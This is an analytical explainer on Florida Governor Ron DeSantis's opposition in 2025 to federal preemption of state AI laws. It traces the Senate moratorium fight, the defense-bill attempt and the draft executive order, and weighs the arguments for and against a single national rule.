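# Ron DeSantis's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws in late 2025

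## The attempts to stop states from regulating AI, May to November 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Washington tried twice to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence. The first attempt, which began as a ten-year ban in that year's tax and spending bill, failed in the Senate on 1 July. The second came in November, when House leaders looked for a way to add a measure against state AI laws to the annual defense bill, and a draft executive order with the same aim leaked from the White House. Democrats objected, as did several Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, who called the effort federal overreach and a subsidy to Big Tech.

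DeSantis has governed Florida since January 2019 and is in his last term, because the state constitution does not allow a third in a row. He ran against Donald Trump for the 2024 Republican presidential nomination and lost.

Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI, but many states had passed AI laws of their own. According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats in Congress, 38 states adopted around 100 AI measures in 2025. Some state laws dealt with deepfakes or insurers' use of AI. Others, notably in California and Colorado, imposed duties on companies that build or use AI systems.

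### Preemption, with and without a replacement

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution ranks valid federal statutes above state ones, so Congress can displace state rules on any subject within its powers. For AI, the relevant power is the power to regulate interstate commerce. A federal agency can also preempt state law, but only with authority from Congress.

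Congress can use this power in two ways. It can impose a moratorium, which in this dispute means a ban, for a fixed number of years, on states making or enforcing AI laws. Or it can write a federal standard, a set of national rules that replaces the state ones. Suppose a state requires companies to tell users when they are talking to a chatbot. Under a moratorium, the state could no longer enforce that rule, and companies wouldn't have to tell users unless an older law required it. Under a federal standard, Congress would decide what companies must disclose, which could be more or less than the state had required. Politicians on both sides often conflated the two, but someone can oppose a moratorium without opposing a federal standard.

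### The ten-year moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

In May, the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) wrote a moratorium that would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years after enactment. The text made some exceptions, including one for criminal laws, but set no federal rules to replace the state and local laws it blocked. Tech Policy Press (2025) dates its release to 11 May. The House approved the bill containing the moratorium on 22 May, according to the advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025).

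Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate by a simple majority. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget out of reconciliation bills, and a flat ban on state laws is hard to present as a budget item. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that the new text would add $500 million for AI infrastructure to the federal BEAD broadband program, and that a state that wanted a share would have to pause its AI rules. By late June the drafters had also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", as Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) reported, though it still lasted ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on whether provisions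 comply with the Byrd Rule, allowed it.

Supporters and opponents disagreed about how much funding a state would have lost by refusing the condition. According to a Senate Commerce Committee fact sheet, only the new money was at stake, because a state had to accept the pause "if - and only if" it chose to take part of the $500 million. Opponents on the committee argued in a memo that the wording affected the entire $42.45 billion program, because it blocked further broadband spending until a state certified its compliance. The Center for American Progress' *4 Reasons the Senate’s AI Pause Should Be Opposed* (2025) mentions reports that the drafters had narrowed the text on this point by 27 June. Democrats did not accept that the revision had solved the problem.

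The critics at the Center for American Progress also cited a preliminary count by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, which found that the pause would probably have blocked more than 170 existing laws in the states that took the money. One was an Alabama law that makes it a crime to spread deceptive AI-generated campaign media. The pause was broadly worded, though the count comes from opponents, who had reason to read it broadly. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium, for now* reported that by late June the opposition included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and state legislators from all 50 states. According to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors.

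Cruz then made a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the Republican holdouts. Their revised text, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), cut the pause to five years and exempted generally applicable state laws on matters such as child online safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But such laws could apply to AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden". A court would have had to decide whether a child-safety law that heavily burdened chatbots, for example, passed that test. Blackburn backed out on the night of Monday 30 June. She told the Senate that there were "problems with the language" and that Congress had shown it could not legislate on new technology, while the states had passed laws protecting children and performers.

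Cruz called up the five-year compromise and withdrew it without a vote. Blackburn then offered an amendment to strike the AI section from the bill, and the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. This removed the older ten-year pause, which the House had passed as an outright ban but which by then bound only states that took federal money. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) describes the struck provision as a five-year freeze, but the five-year text was in the amendment that Cruz had just withdrawn. Senators voted on the morning of Tuesday 1 July, though the Congressional Record files the vote under Monday 30 June because the sitting began that day and ran through the night.

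Opponents of the measure have cited the 99 to 1 vote ever since, but it is weaker evidence of opposition to preemption than it looks. Cruz voted with the majority. He had suggested a voice vote, saying that many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. By then the measure was dead, and a senator who liked the idea had little to gain by going on record for it. Cruz claimed that the compromise "would have passed easily" a few hours earlier and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. Nobody can check the first claim, since the Senate never voted on the compromise. The count shows that almost no senator would defend this text once the deal had collapsed, but some of the 99 may have supported preemption in another form.

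The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July and Trump signed it the next day. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House committee where the moratorium began, promised to keep working for preemption. Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which included two ideas that came back in November. According to Covington's Inside Global Tech, the White House used the plan to tell agencies to limit funding to states with "burdensome" AI laws and to urge the Federal Communications Commission to look into preemption.

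### The defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, sets policy for the US military. Congress passes one every year, and few members want to be seen voting against it, so a measure that might not pass alone has a better chance as part of the NDAA. The Byrd Rule covers only reconciliation bills, so supporters would no longer have to present preemption of state AI laws as a condition on broadband money. But an ordinary bill generally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so they would have to win over some Democrats.

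On Monday 17 November, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News that House Republican leaders were considering adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2026. Negotiators meant to finish the bill that same week, Quinlan (2025) noted in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The House and the Senate had each already passed a version without AI preemption, as MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned against the summer moratorium. Negotiators would therefore have had to add the ban during private talks over the final text.

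Trump backed the plan the next evening, 18 November, in a post on Truth Social. He wrote that state overregulation threatened an AI investment boom, that some states were trying to build "Woke AI", and that China would easily catch up unless the United States had "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". He told Congress to "put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". "Patchwork" became the supporters' standard word for differing state AI laws.

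It was unclear what the November proposal would do. Trump had asked for a federal standard, Quinlan described Scalise's plan as a moratorium, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), which drew on people familiar with the talks, reported that the provision would preempt "some state laws". Those are three different measures, and MacKenzie wrote that week that House leaders had released neither a text nor an outline of the measure's scope or length. On 4 December, after Scalise had given up on using the defense bill, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) still reported that it was "not clear" what the text would have been. There is therefore no good basis for calling the November proposal a ten-year ban. The ten-year term comes from the summer measure, and Scalise's version may have been shorter or narrower, or may have come with federal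 rules.

### The draft executive order

On Wednesday 19 November, a six-page draft of the executive order circulated under the title "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The newsletter Transformer published it, and a reader posted a transcription, *Rumored Trump EO*, on the forum LessWrong.

The draft opens with a statement of purpose in Trump's voice, and most of its complaints are about two states. California had just enacted SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The drafters called it "complex and burdensome" and said it rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might cause a catastrophe. Colorado's AI law addresses discrimination by automated systems, and the drafters argued that it might push developers to make their models give false results to avoid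 unequal outcomes between groups. They blamed both laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning, roughly, people who stir up alarm about AI to get rules that suit themselves. The operative provisions would have applied to any state whose laws the administration found objectionable, and they mention neither California nor Colorado.

The first of those provisions gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court. It could argue that a law conflicted with existing federal regulations, unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, or was otherwise unlawful. The commerce argument would rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a court doctrine that bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted. Hendrix (2025),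 in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, cited an observation by Transformer's Shakeel Hashim that the idea resembled a recent policy paper from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The Secretary of Commerce would have 90 days to publish a list of state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. The task force would use the list to find targets, and the list would also determine which states could lose money.

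The money again came from BEAD, the broadband program from the summer fight. As far as federal law allowed, a state with a listed law would lose its "non-deployment funds", the part of its grant left after paying to build networks. Broadband Breakfast put these funds at $21 billion across all states and territories, far more than the $500 million Cruz had offered. Federal agencies would also review their other discretionary grants to see if they could require a state either to pass no conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it in any year when it took the money.

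The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would also have 90 days from the Commerce list to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. SB 53 is the obvious example of a law that such a standard could displace. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would issue a policy statement on state laws that make developers change truthful answers. The FTC would argue that such laws order developers to deceive consumers, which federal law forbids, so federal law should override them. The argument was plainly aimed at Colorado, and it works only if the Colorado law requires untrue outputs. The drafters asserted that it does but gave no example.

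Finally, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, would work with the White House legislative office on a proposal for Congress to create a uniform federal framework that preempted conflicting state laws. The drafters did not describe what that framework would contain. Lawyers at Public Citizen noted that the order would not itself strike down any state law or create a federal standard with immediate effect. In the meantime, it would put pressure on states through lawsuits and the threat of lost grants. According to Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025), this would have far less force than legislation, and the draft was still changing. A White House spokesperson told Politico that any discussion of possible executive orders was "speculation". Trump had not signed an order, and the defense negotiators still hoped to finish their bill by the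 end of the week.

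## What DeSantis said against preemption, and his arguments

DeSantis criticized the first proposed moratorium in June, while the Senate was still considering it and months before House leaders turned to the defense bill. On 30 June, the day before senators struck the moratorium, he vetoed a Florida AI bill, HB 827, which seems at first to conflict with his later calls for state action. The bill would have required the state's Department of Commerce to study AI's effect on jobs, and only one legislator had voted against it. According to Turner's *Taking Issue with ‘Tech Overlords’*, DeSantis wrote in his veto letter that AI was changing so quickly that the report "would likely be obsolete by the time it was actually published". The sponsor, Leonard Spencer, a Democrat, answered that the bill was a way to understand the technology and did not regulate it.

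In Jacksonville in July, DeSantis said Florida would develop its own approach to AI because "we can't just turn the reins over to a bunch of tech overlords". Later that month, in Panama City, he used the same phrase about the moratorium and pointed out that House Republicans had passed it. NTD's *DeSantis Announces ‘Individual Bill of Rights’ to Protect Floridians From AI* (2025) reports that remark and his 5 September speech to the State Freedom Caucus Summit, where he first promised an AI "bill of rights" and said he did not want "a handful of oligarchs in Silicon Valley" to govern him.

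He returned to the subject in a speech to the Buckley Institute shortly before the defense bill plan became public. According to Citizen Portal's *DeSantis warns of big tech power and urges limits on AI* (2025), an AI-written summary dated 15 November, he argued that a ten-year moratorium would go against conservative principles of state authority, and warned that a few large firms wanted subsidies and guarantees that could make AI "too big to fail". The summary is weak evidence of his exact words, but its themes match what he posted a few days later.

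### The posts of 18 November and the weeks after

On Tuesday 18 November, the day after Scalise told Punchbowl News about the defense bill plan, DeSantis responded with two posts on X. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative site that campaigns against online censorship, quotes both. In the first, he wrote that "Stripping states of jurisdiction to regulate AI is a subsidy to Big Tech". He argued that it would also leave states unable to deal with online censorship of political speech, "predatory applications that target children", intellectual property infringement, and the strain that data centers put on power and water supplies. He described AI as the biggest economic and cultural change under way, and said that preventing people from steering it "via self-government" was federal overreach that "lets technology companies run wild". In the second post he predicted that AI would harm children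 as social media had, because tech companies want their products to be "as addictive as possible".

The draft order leaked the next day, so neither post could have been a reply to it. That same week, DeSantis spoke at a rural economic summit in Ocala, where his main worry was jobs. Costeines (2025), in *DeSantis Cautions Against Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Jobs*, reports that he said AI might undercut white-collar work such as accounting, and asked why government would subsidize something that could "cause problems for folks". DeSantis also said that his wife and children had made songs with AI, and that he had used the chatbot Grok to find a football game.

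DeSantis's view of the draft order in its first days is harder to establish. He held a press conference in Crystal River on Friday 21 November. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, had written that the administration might issue the order as early as that day. WIOD's *Florida Lawmakers Prepare For Major Debate Over AI Rules* (2025) reported that DeSantis objected to federal leaders who wanted national control of AI rules. Another automated summary, Citizen Portal's *DeSantis warns of concentrated tech power, previews state approach to AI* (2025), probably describes the same event. It quotes him as saying "I reject that" about the idea that the federal government should take over. Neither account reports that he named the order. His earliest known dated post about an executive order is from 8 December.

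In another post from around this time, which begins "I oppose stripping Florida of our ability to legislate", DeSantis wrote that a ten-year moratorium would stop Florida from enacting protections for "individuals, children and families". The exact date is uncertain, but he had posted it by the time of his 4 December announcement, because Washington Examiner's *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal as Trump warns states* quoted it in covering that event.

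### The press conference of 4 December and the post of 8 December

DeSantis announced his own AI rules on 4 December in The Villages, Florida. He also used the event to attack the moratorium, although Scalise had given up on passing it through the defense bill two days earlier. DeSantis said the moratorium would put "every state in handcuffs", according to WLRN's *‘Age of darkness and deceit’*. WUSF's *DeSantis proposes Florida AI bill of rights to address 'obvious dangers'* quotes him as saying that states have both a right and "a responsibility" to set guardrails.

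Megan Garcia of Orlando spoke at the event. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to fictional characters. Garcia described the chatbot's messages as sexual grooming and said an adult who had written them would be in jail.

DeSantis also disputed the claim that the United States needs preemption to stay ahead of China. He said that if the government wanted something like a Manhattan Project for military superiority, it should explain how that would work, but that a consumer chatbot was "not beating China". He added that China does not let its own children come to such harm and is "not in a race to do AI slop", as News 6's *‘AI slop:’ Florida governor calls for artificial-intelligence bill of rights* (2025) reported. This is a fair reply to anyone who defends every AI product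 in the name of national security, but a weaker one to those who think that the same companies and models serve both markets, so that a rule written for chatbots also slows national security work.

On Monday 8 December, Trump announced on Truth Social that he would sign a "ONE RULE Executive Order" that week, arguing that a company could not be expected to get 50 approvals. Route Fifty's *‘AI Week’ crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025) noted that DeSantis responded on X within hours, without naming the president. DeSantis wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", and that Congress "could, theoretically" do so but had not offered "any coherent regulatory scheme". In the same post, according to WUSF's *President Donald Trump eyes AI regulation amid Florida attention*, he said Congress had only wanted to block the states for ten years,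 "which would be an AI amnesty", and he doubted that something so unpopular had the votes.

### Preemption as a subsidy

A subsidy normally means public money, and a ban on state AI laws gives companies none. DeSantis did not explain why he used the word, but his reasoning seems to be that AI products harm some people, and state rules make companies spend money to prevent the harm or pay for it afterwards. On this view, if Congress removes the rules, the harm remains, parents, artists or electricity customers bear it, and the companies keep the savings. Economists sometimes call this an implicit subsidy, for instance when a factory does not have to pay for its pollution.

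On 4 December he added that companies would push products out quickly, making such harm more likely, because they had put billions of dollars into data centers and were "in a race to try to monetize" them.

DeSantis's argument that preemption is a subsidy takes for granted who should bear the cost. Excusing a company from protection it owes a 14-year-old user is a gift to the company, but abolishing an expensive state rule that prevents little harm only removes a burden. Unless DeSantis can distinguish the two cases, every act of deregulation becomes a subsidy, including the ones he is proud of in Florida. Jamison (2025) praises him for that record in *Governor DeSantis Should Champion AI Innovation, Not Regulate It*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute. But Jamison makes the argument look weaker than it is by quoting DeSantis as if he had called any failure to regulate AI a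 subsidy. DeSantis had applied the word to taking the power to regulate away from states, which is consistent with a state considering a rule and deciding against it.

The size of the supposed subsidy would also depend on the measure's wording. A company that no longer has to follow state AI rules may still face ordinary lawsuits over negligence or defective products, and Garcia had sued Character.AI before Florida had any of the rules DeSantis was proposing. House leaders never released the November measure, so it is impossible to say whether it would have stopped suits like Garcia's.

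DeSantis also talked about subsidies in the literal sense. Bloomberg Government's *Florida’s DeSantis Proposes New AI Safeguards on Privacy, Minors* (2025) quotes him at the press conference mocking people who think the right policy is to give Big Tech "whatever they want, subsidize it". He also asked whether anyone in the room would volunteer to pay higher utility bills for a giant data center in the middle of The Villages, and said he saw no hands. If residents pay more for electricity so that a data center can pay less, they are subsidizing it. But that subsidy comes from how a state sets utility rates, and Florida could end it without winning the argument about preemption.

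### The four harms and the Florida AI Bill of Rights

The second, more concrete argument is that preemption would stop states from dealing with the four harms in the 18 November post. DeSantis's example of what Florida stood to lose was his 4 December proposal, which combined an AI Bill of Rights for consumers with rules on data centers. *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (Florida Governor's Press Office, 2025) lists both parts in full. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis Announces Proposed Citizens Bill of Rights* that nobody had yet filed the proposal as a bill, so there was no statutory wording to examine.

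The best test of his claim is the House's May moratorium on state laws about AI and automated decision systems, because its text was public. The moratorium would have blocked much more of the Florida proposal for some harms than for others.

For children his case is strong. Parents would have been able to read their child's conversations with a chatbot and set the hours when the child could use it, and the company would have had to alert them if the child showed "concerning behavior". These are rules about AI systems and nothing else, so the May text would almost certainly have stopped Florida from enforcing them. The same goes for several protections that were not only for children:

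- Companies would have had to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI.
- No one could have offered "licensed" therapy or mental health counseling through AI.
- Insurers could not have let AI alone decide to reduce or deny a claim, and the state's insurance regulator could have inspected their models.

The notice to consumers might also have put Florida on the draft order's list of offending states, because the drafters objected to some mandatory disclosures.

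DeSantis also wanted to restrict data centers. His proposals would have barred utilities from charging residents more to support the largest ones, ended taxpayer subsidies for Big Tech, protected water supplies, and let local governments refuse to allow data centers. They would also have kept data centers off agricultural land and required noise reviews. Nearly all of these measures regulate land, water and electricity rates, so a ban on laws about AI models and systems would probably have left them alone unless its drafters had deliberately included them. They may have been the most popular part of the package, but they are a poor example of what preemption would block.

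On intellectual property, the proposal would have stopped AI from using a person's name, image or likeness without consent where the use had some link to harm or to the sale of a product. States have long provided this kind of protection, and a broad moratorium could have interfered with it. But according to the summary of his Buckley Institute speech, DeSantis had also complained that AI systems could take in other people's work without paying for it. That is mainly a copyright issue, and federal copyright law already overrides equivalent state rights, so Florida couldn't have done much about it even without a moratorium.

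Censorship of political speech came first in the 18 November post but is not on the 4 December list. The closest Florida measure is an older social media law that lets residents sue platforms over some kinds of censorship and fines companies that ban political candidates. MRC Free Speech America suggested that a moratorium might prevent the enforcement of laws like this one. That could happen if a court counted a platform's moderation software as an automated decision system. The Supreme Court had sent the case over the law back to a lower court in 2024, so the law's future was doubtful even without a moratorium.

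The package would also have renewed Florida's existing protections against deepfakes, restricted the sale of personal data, and kept state and local agencies from using DeepSeek and other Chinese AI tools. At the press conference, DeSantis added that lawyers should have to disclose when they use AI in their filings. The May text exempted criminal laws, so at least some of the deepfake rules would have remained in force, and a limit on what the state's own agencies may use is hardly the kind of regulation companies were complaining about. DeSantis was right that a moratorium would have blocked the chatbot rules at the center of his proposal, but he overstated how much else it would have blocked.

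### Self-government and overreach

DeSantis's third argument is about democratic control and does not depend on any particular harm. He argued that if AI is changing the economy and the culture more than anything else is, people should be able to shape it through the officials they elect, and a moratorium would prevent that. In The Villages, he described the alternative as letting a handful of tech companies "drive the train" while everyone else is "just along for the ride".

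Members of Congress are elected too, however, so Americans would still be governing themselves under a national AI law. The argument therefore depends on a further premise. It could be that states are the right level for such decisions, which is a respectable conservative view but would be as much a reason to oppose a good federal law as a bad one. Or it could be that Congress would remove the states' rules without replacing them, leaving no elected body in charge. DeSantis moved between the two. His rhetoric about "oligarchs" and "overlords" fits the second better, since it presents the conflict as voters against companies rather than Florida against Washington.

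Florida Republicans disagreed about whether the states should take the lead. On 8 December, a spokeswoman for Daniel Perez, the speaker of the Florida House, said that any conversation about a larger regulatory framework belonged "at the federal level".

DeSantis mostly argued that Congress would be wrong to preempt state AI laws, not that it lacked the power. On 4 December he called a ten-year moratorium an overreach "as a matter of policy", though WLRN also reported him as saying that it could be unconstitutional. The report conflated the moratorium with the leaked draft order, which contained no ten-year ban, so it is hard to tell which he meant. Four days later he granted that Congress could preempt state laws in theory, but he maintained that the president has no power to do so by executive order. That directly answered Trump's "One Rulebook" but did not fully answer the leaked draft,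 which relied largely on lawsuits and the threat of lost grants.

### "AI amnesty"

In his post of 8 December, DeSantis complained that Congress wanted to suspend the states' AI rules without writing any of its own. "Amnesty" is a loaded word among Republicans, who use it against plans to legalize undocumented immigrants, but it isn't quite accurate here. An amnesty forgives past offenses, while a moratorium would mostly have let companies ignore state AI rules in the years ahead, so "temporary immunity" would be closer.

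The factual claim behind the word is well supported for the House's summer text. It is less certain for the autumn measure, which might have come with federal rules. Trump had asked for a federal standard, but by 8 December neither he nor Congress had said what it would contain, so DeSantis could fairly say that no coherent scheme was on offer.

Supporters of preemption could have met this argument more easily than his other three, by writing a federal law with real duties in it. A federal rule that gave parents control over children's chatbots would also have greatly weakened his argument about harms. DeSantis did not say whether he would accept such a law. His reference to a missing "regulatory scheme" suggests that he might, but he also spoke of a state's right and responsibility to act, so he would probably still want Florida to be free to go further.

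### The risks he stressed and the ones he left out

DeSantis mentioned children in nearly everything he said on the subject. On 8 December he wrote that AI would be "so much worse for kids than social media" without guardrails. He also spoke often about jobs, though he had much less to offer on them. He told the audience in The Villages that some businesses saw AI as a way to employ fewer people, but nothing in the proposal he announced that day dealt with employment. In June he had vetoed the only bill that would have studied the issue.

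DeSantis worried that people would misuse AI and that the public would no longer be able to tell what is real, though some of his language, out of context, sounds like a warning about catastrophe. He said that "we cannot turn it all over to machines" and that AI could bring "an age of darkness and deceit". He said he hoped AI would help cure cancer, but that, given human nature, there would be "huge temptations to take this in a very bad direction".

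California's SB 53 deals with another kind of danger, that the most advanced models might contribute to a disaster such as mass deaths. DeSantis did not raise that possibility in these statements, and his proposal would not have required developers of those models to publish safety plans or report incidents. This partly protected him from the administration's main complaint about SB 53, that it rested on "purely speculative" fears, because Garcia's son had already died. But it also meant he gave California no help in defending its law on the merits. His argument for self-government still covers SB 53, because it is about who makes a rule, whatever danger the rule addresses.

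## The case for a single national rule, and why the defense bill left it out

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, did not object to SB 53 on its own. On the All-In podcast in autumn 2025, he complained that every state would want its own version, and that startups would have to work out what to report to each state and when. He said the European Union, which Republicans often cite as a warning against overregulation, had at least tried to settle on one authority. MeriTalk reported him saying "We're gonna have 50" while the EU would have one.

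### The cost of fifty sets of rules

A company usually offers the same AI model in every state. If states define a reportable incident differently or set different reporting deadlines, the company has to pay lawyers to track the differences, then either run separate procedures or follow the strictest rule everywhere. Much of that work costs a ten-person firm about as much as it costs Google, so it takes a far larger share of the small firm's budget.

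Ted Cruz argued for a single national rule on competition grounds. In May 2025 he warned that without small AI companies "Big Tech giants" would "corner the market", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He also credited the light regulation of the internet under Bill Clinton with helping American firms outgrow European ones. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, said a patchwork of state laws would "crush startups", in a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee circulated that summer.

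If state rules weigh most on small firms, removing them would help smaller competitors, which counters DeSantis's claim that preemption is a subsidy to Big Tech. But Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) lists Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investor Andreessen Horowitz among those that had argued for a federal standard overriding state rules. Preemption could save money for both large and small companies, but the support of these companies makes it hard to present as a check on Big Tech.

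The argument about startups also depends on the law in question. The main duties in SB 53 fall on large developers of the most advanced models, according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*, so a ten-person startup would have little to report. Colorado's law supports Sacks's argument better. It covers businesses that develop or use AI for consequential decisions about people, and it requires them to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. A small firm might well need a lawyer to interpret that standard.

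Sacks tried to show the size of the problem in a post on X on 8 December, counting more than 1,200 state AI bills and over 100 enacted measures, according to Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025). These numbers are a poor measure of the burden on AI companies, because most bills never pass and some of the laws impose no requirements on them. Texas, for example, banned governments from using AI to decide who gets welfare benefits, according to a Washington Post article that ran as the Daily Herald's *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*. Trump exaggerated further when he said that developers needed "a central source of approval" and should not have to go to California, New York and Illinois, as *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reported. Neither SB 53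 nor the Colorado law requires a company to get state approval before releasing a model.

DeSantis said little about compliance costs, so other opponents of preemption answered that complaint. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues that the complaint "rings hollow" because nearly every other consumer industry, including carmaking, copes with local rules. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told reporters it was "telling" that AI companies had not challenged the state laws in court. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since SB 53 and the Colorado law had not yet taken effect.

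The costs are probably real, but nobody showed that they were large. Much of the argument about China also depends on their size. Sacks warned that a patchwork would slow American companies and let China "race ahead", and Cruz said that the winner's values would "affect all of AI", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Even if Cruz was right about the stakes, a California reporting rule might not decide the race. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pointed out in a letter to congressional leaders that his state was home to 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies, and took this as proof that regulation and innovation can coexist (California Attorney General (2025)). But most of those companies grew before California had significant AI rules, so their success doesn't show what effect the new rules will have.

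### California's laws and Florida's rights

Carmaking is an awkward example for opponents of preemption because manufacturers have at times built cars for the whole country to California's emissions standards. Sacks feared the same would happen with AI. In his 8 December post, he described a model that a company develops in one state, trains in a second, runs in a third and delivers over national networks. He argued that this is plainly interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. MRC Free Speech America reported that he told Republican states their efforts to protect conservatives from biased AI would have "limited effectiveness" while states like California had the most market power. On Sacks's view, the freedom to legislate that DeSantis was defending would achieve less than DeSantis thought.

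Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law made a more careful version of the argument in a Bloomberg column, which the Washington Examiner summarized. He argued that a state's laws should end at its borders. Because companies cannot realistically train a separate model for each state, he said, a California or New York rule about how to build a model affects people elsewhere who never consented to it. Frazier traced the worry to the 1780s, when states routinely tried to enforce their laws beyond their borders and James Madison wanted Congress to have a veto over any state law. He would still let states experiment, as long as the effects fell on their own residents.

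This was the supporters' most important argument for DeSantis to answer, because it starts from his own premise that people should govern AI through the officials they elect. If California's rules determine how a chatbot answers a user in Tampa, Floridians are living under a law made by a legislature they did not elect.

DeSantis responded on 15 December at a roundtable in Jupiter, Florida. He said he didn't want California doing "woke" things either, "but that's not a reason to take away Florida's rights", Orlando Weekly reported. He added that tech companies' "muscle memory is to be woke" and that "they don't need California to tell them."

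The remark about muscle memory is the better of the two, and Sacks's own example supports it. Sacks had blamed ideological meddling like Colorado's for "black George Washington", his shorthand for the historically inaccurate images that Google's Gemini produced. But Gemini produced them in early 2024, before Colorado had passed its AI law, so the law could not have caused them.

DeSantis's point about Florida's rights is fair. A bad California law on another subject does not make a Florida law on children's chatbots any worse. But leaving Florida free to legislate would not stop California's rules from shaping the products Floridians use. DeSantis seems to have regarded that as a lesser evil than preemption. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator from Missouri, openly accepted the drawback, saying on the program *Washington Watch* that there was surely "some crazy regulation out there" in some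 states, but "that's why we have federalism", according to The Washington Stand.

Congress could have tried to meet both concerns with a narrower measure that blocked state rules on how companies build a model for everyone, but not rules on how they offer it to a state's residents. Sacks moved some way toward this on 8 December, when he insisted that he was not proposing a moratorium and said that states could still regulate child safety and local AI infrastructure. Those two exceptions would have covered much of what DeSantis was proposing. But the two kinds of rule are hard to separate, because a company that builds parental alerts to satisfy Florida may end up offering them everywhere. Sacks's assurances also came a day after the negotiators released the defense bill without preemption.

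### Jamison's case against regulating at all

On the same day, the American Enterprise Institute published Mark Jamison's reply to DeSantis's "subsidy" post. Sacks wanted Washington to write the rules, but Jamison doubted that Florida needed new rules from anyone. He asked why the state was drifting toward the "regulatory reflexes" of California, Colorado, Illinois and New York, all run by Democrats. He thought the problem was the misuse of AI, not AI itself. He wrote that cheap cars once made it easier to rob banks, and that the right response was to modernize the police.

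Jamison then took up DeSantis's four harms in turn:

- On political speech, he argued that newer platforms such as Bluesky and Mastodon were already giving users more control.
- On children, he pointed to federal investigators who use AI to find predators, and to apps that warn parents of suspicious activity.
- On intellectual property, he preferred to rely on the courts and on signals embedded in AI output that let people trace where it came from.
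- On data centers, he agreed that they should pay for their power and water, but noted that Florida's utility regulator was already examining prices.

Jamison's reply is strongest on data centers, where Florida already had a regulator at work. It is weakest on children, the subject DeSantis cared about most. Jamison wrote about predators who use technology to reach a child, but the messages to Megan Garcia's son came from the chatbot itself, so there was no predator to catch. The history of the car doesn't help him much either, because the police did modernize, but states also introduced license plates and driver's licenses.

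His charge that Florida was copying Democratic states is partly right, because California had also been working on laws to protect children from chatbots, as Bonta mentioned in his letter. But DeSantis had proposed nothing like SB 53's reporting requirements or Colorado's rules on discrimination.

Even if Jamison is right about everything, it doesn't follow that Congress should preempt state laws. He was advising a governor, and Florida could take his advice only if it remained free to decide. The Florida legislature could reject all of DeSantis's proposals without federal preemption.

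### Whether federal rules must come first

Many members of Congress who sympathized with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws still would not support blocking those laws until Congress agreed on replacements. Rob Wittman of Virginia, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said that some states were "really impeding" the technology, but that he did not want to displace their laws without a "really thoughtful framework". Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, told reporters that this proposal was different from a federal standard overriding the states. He said it amounted to "we don't know what the hell we're going to do", with the states forbidden to act in the meantime.

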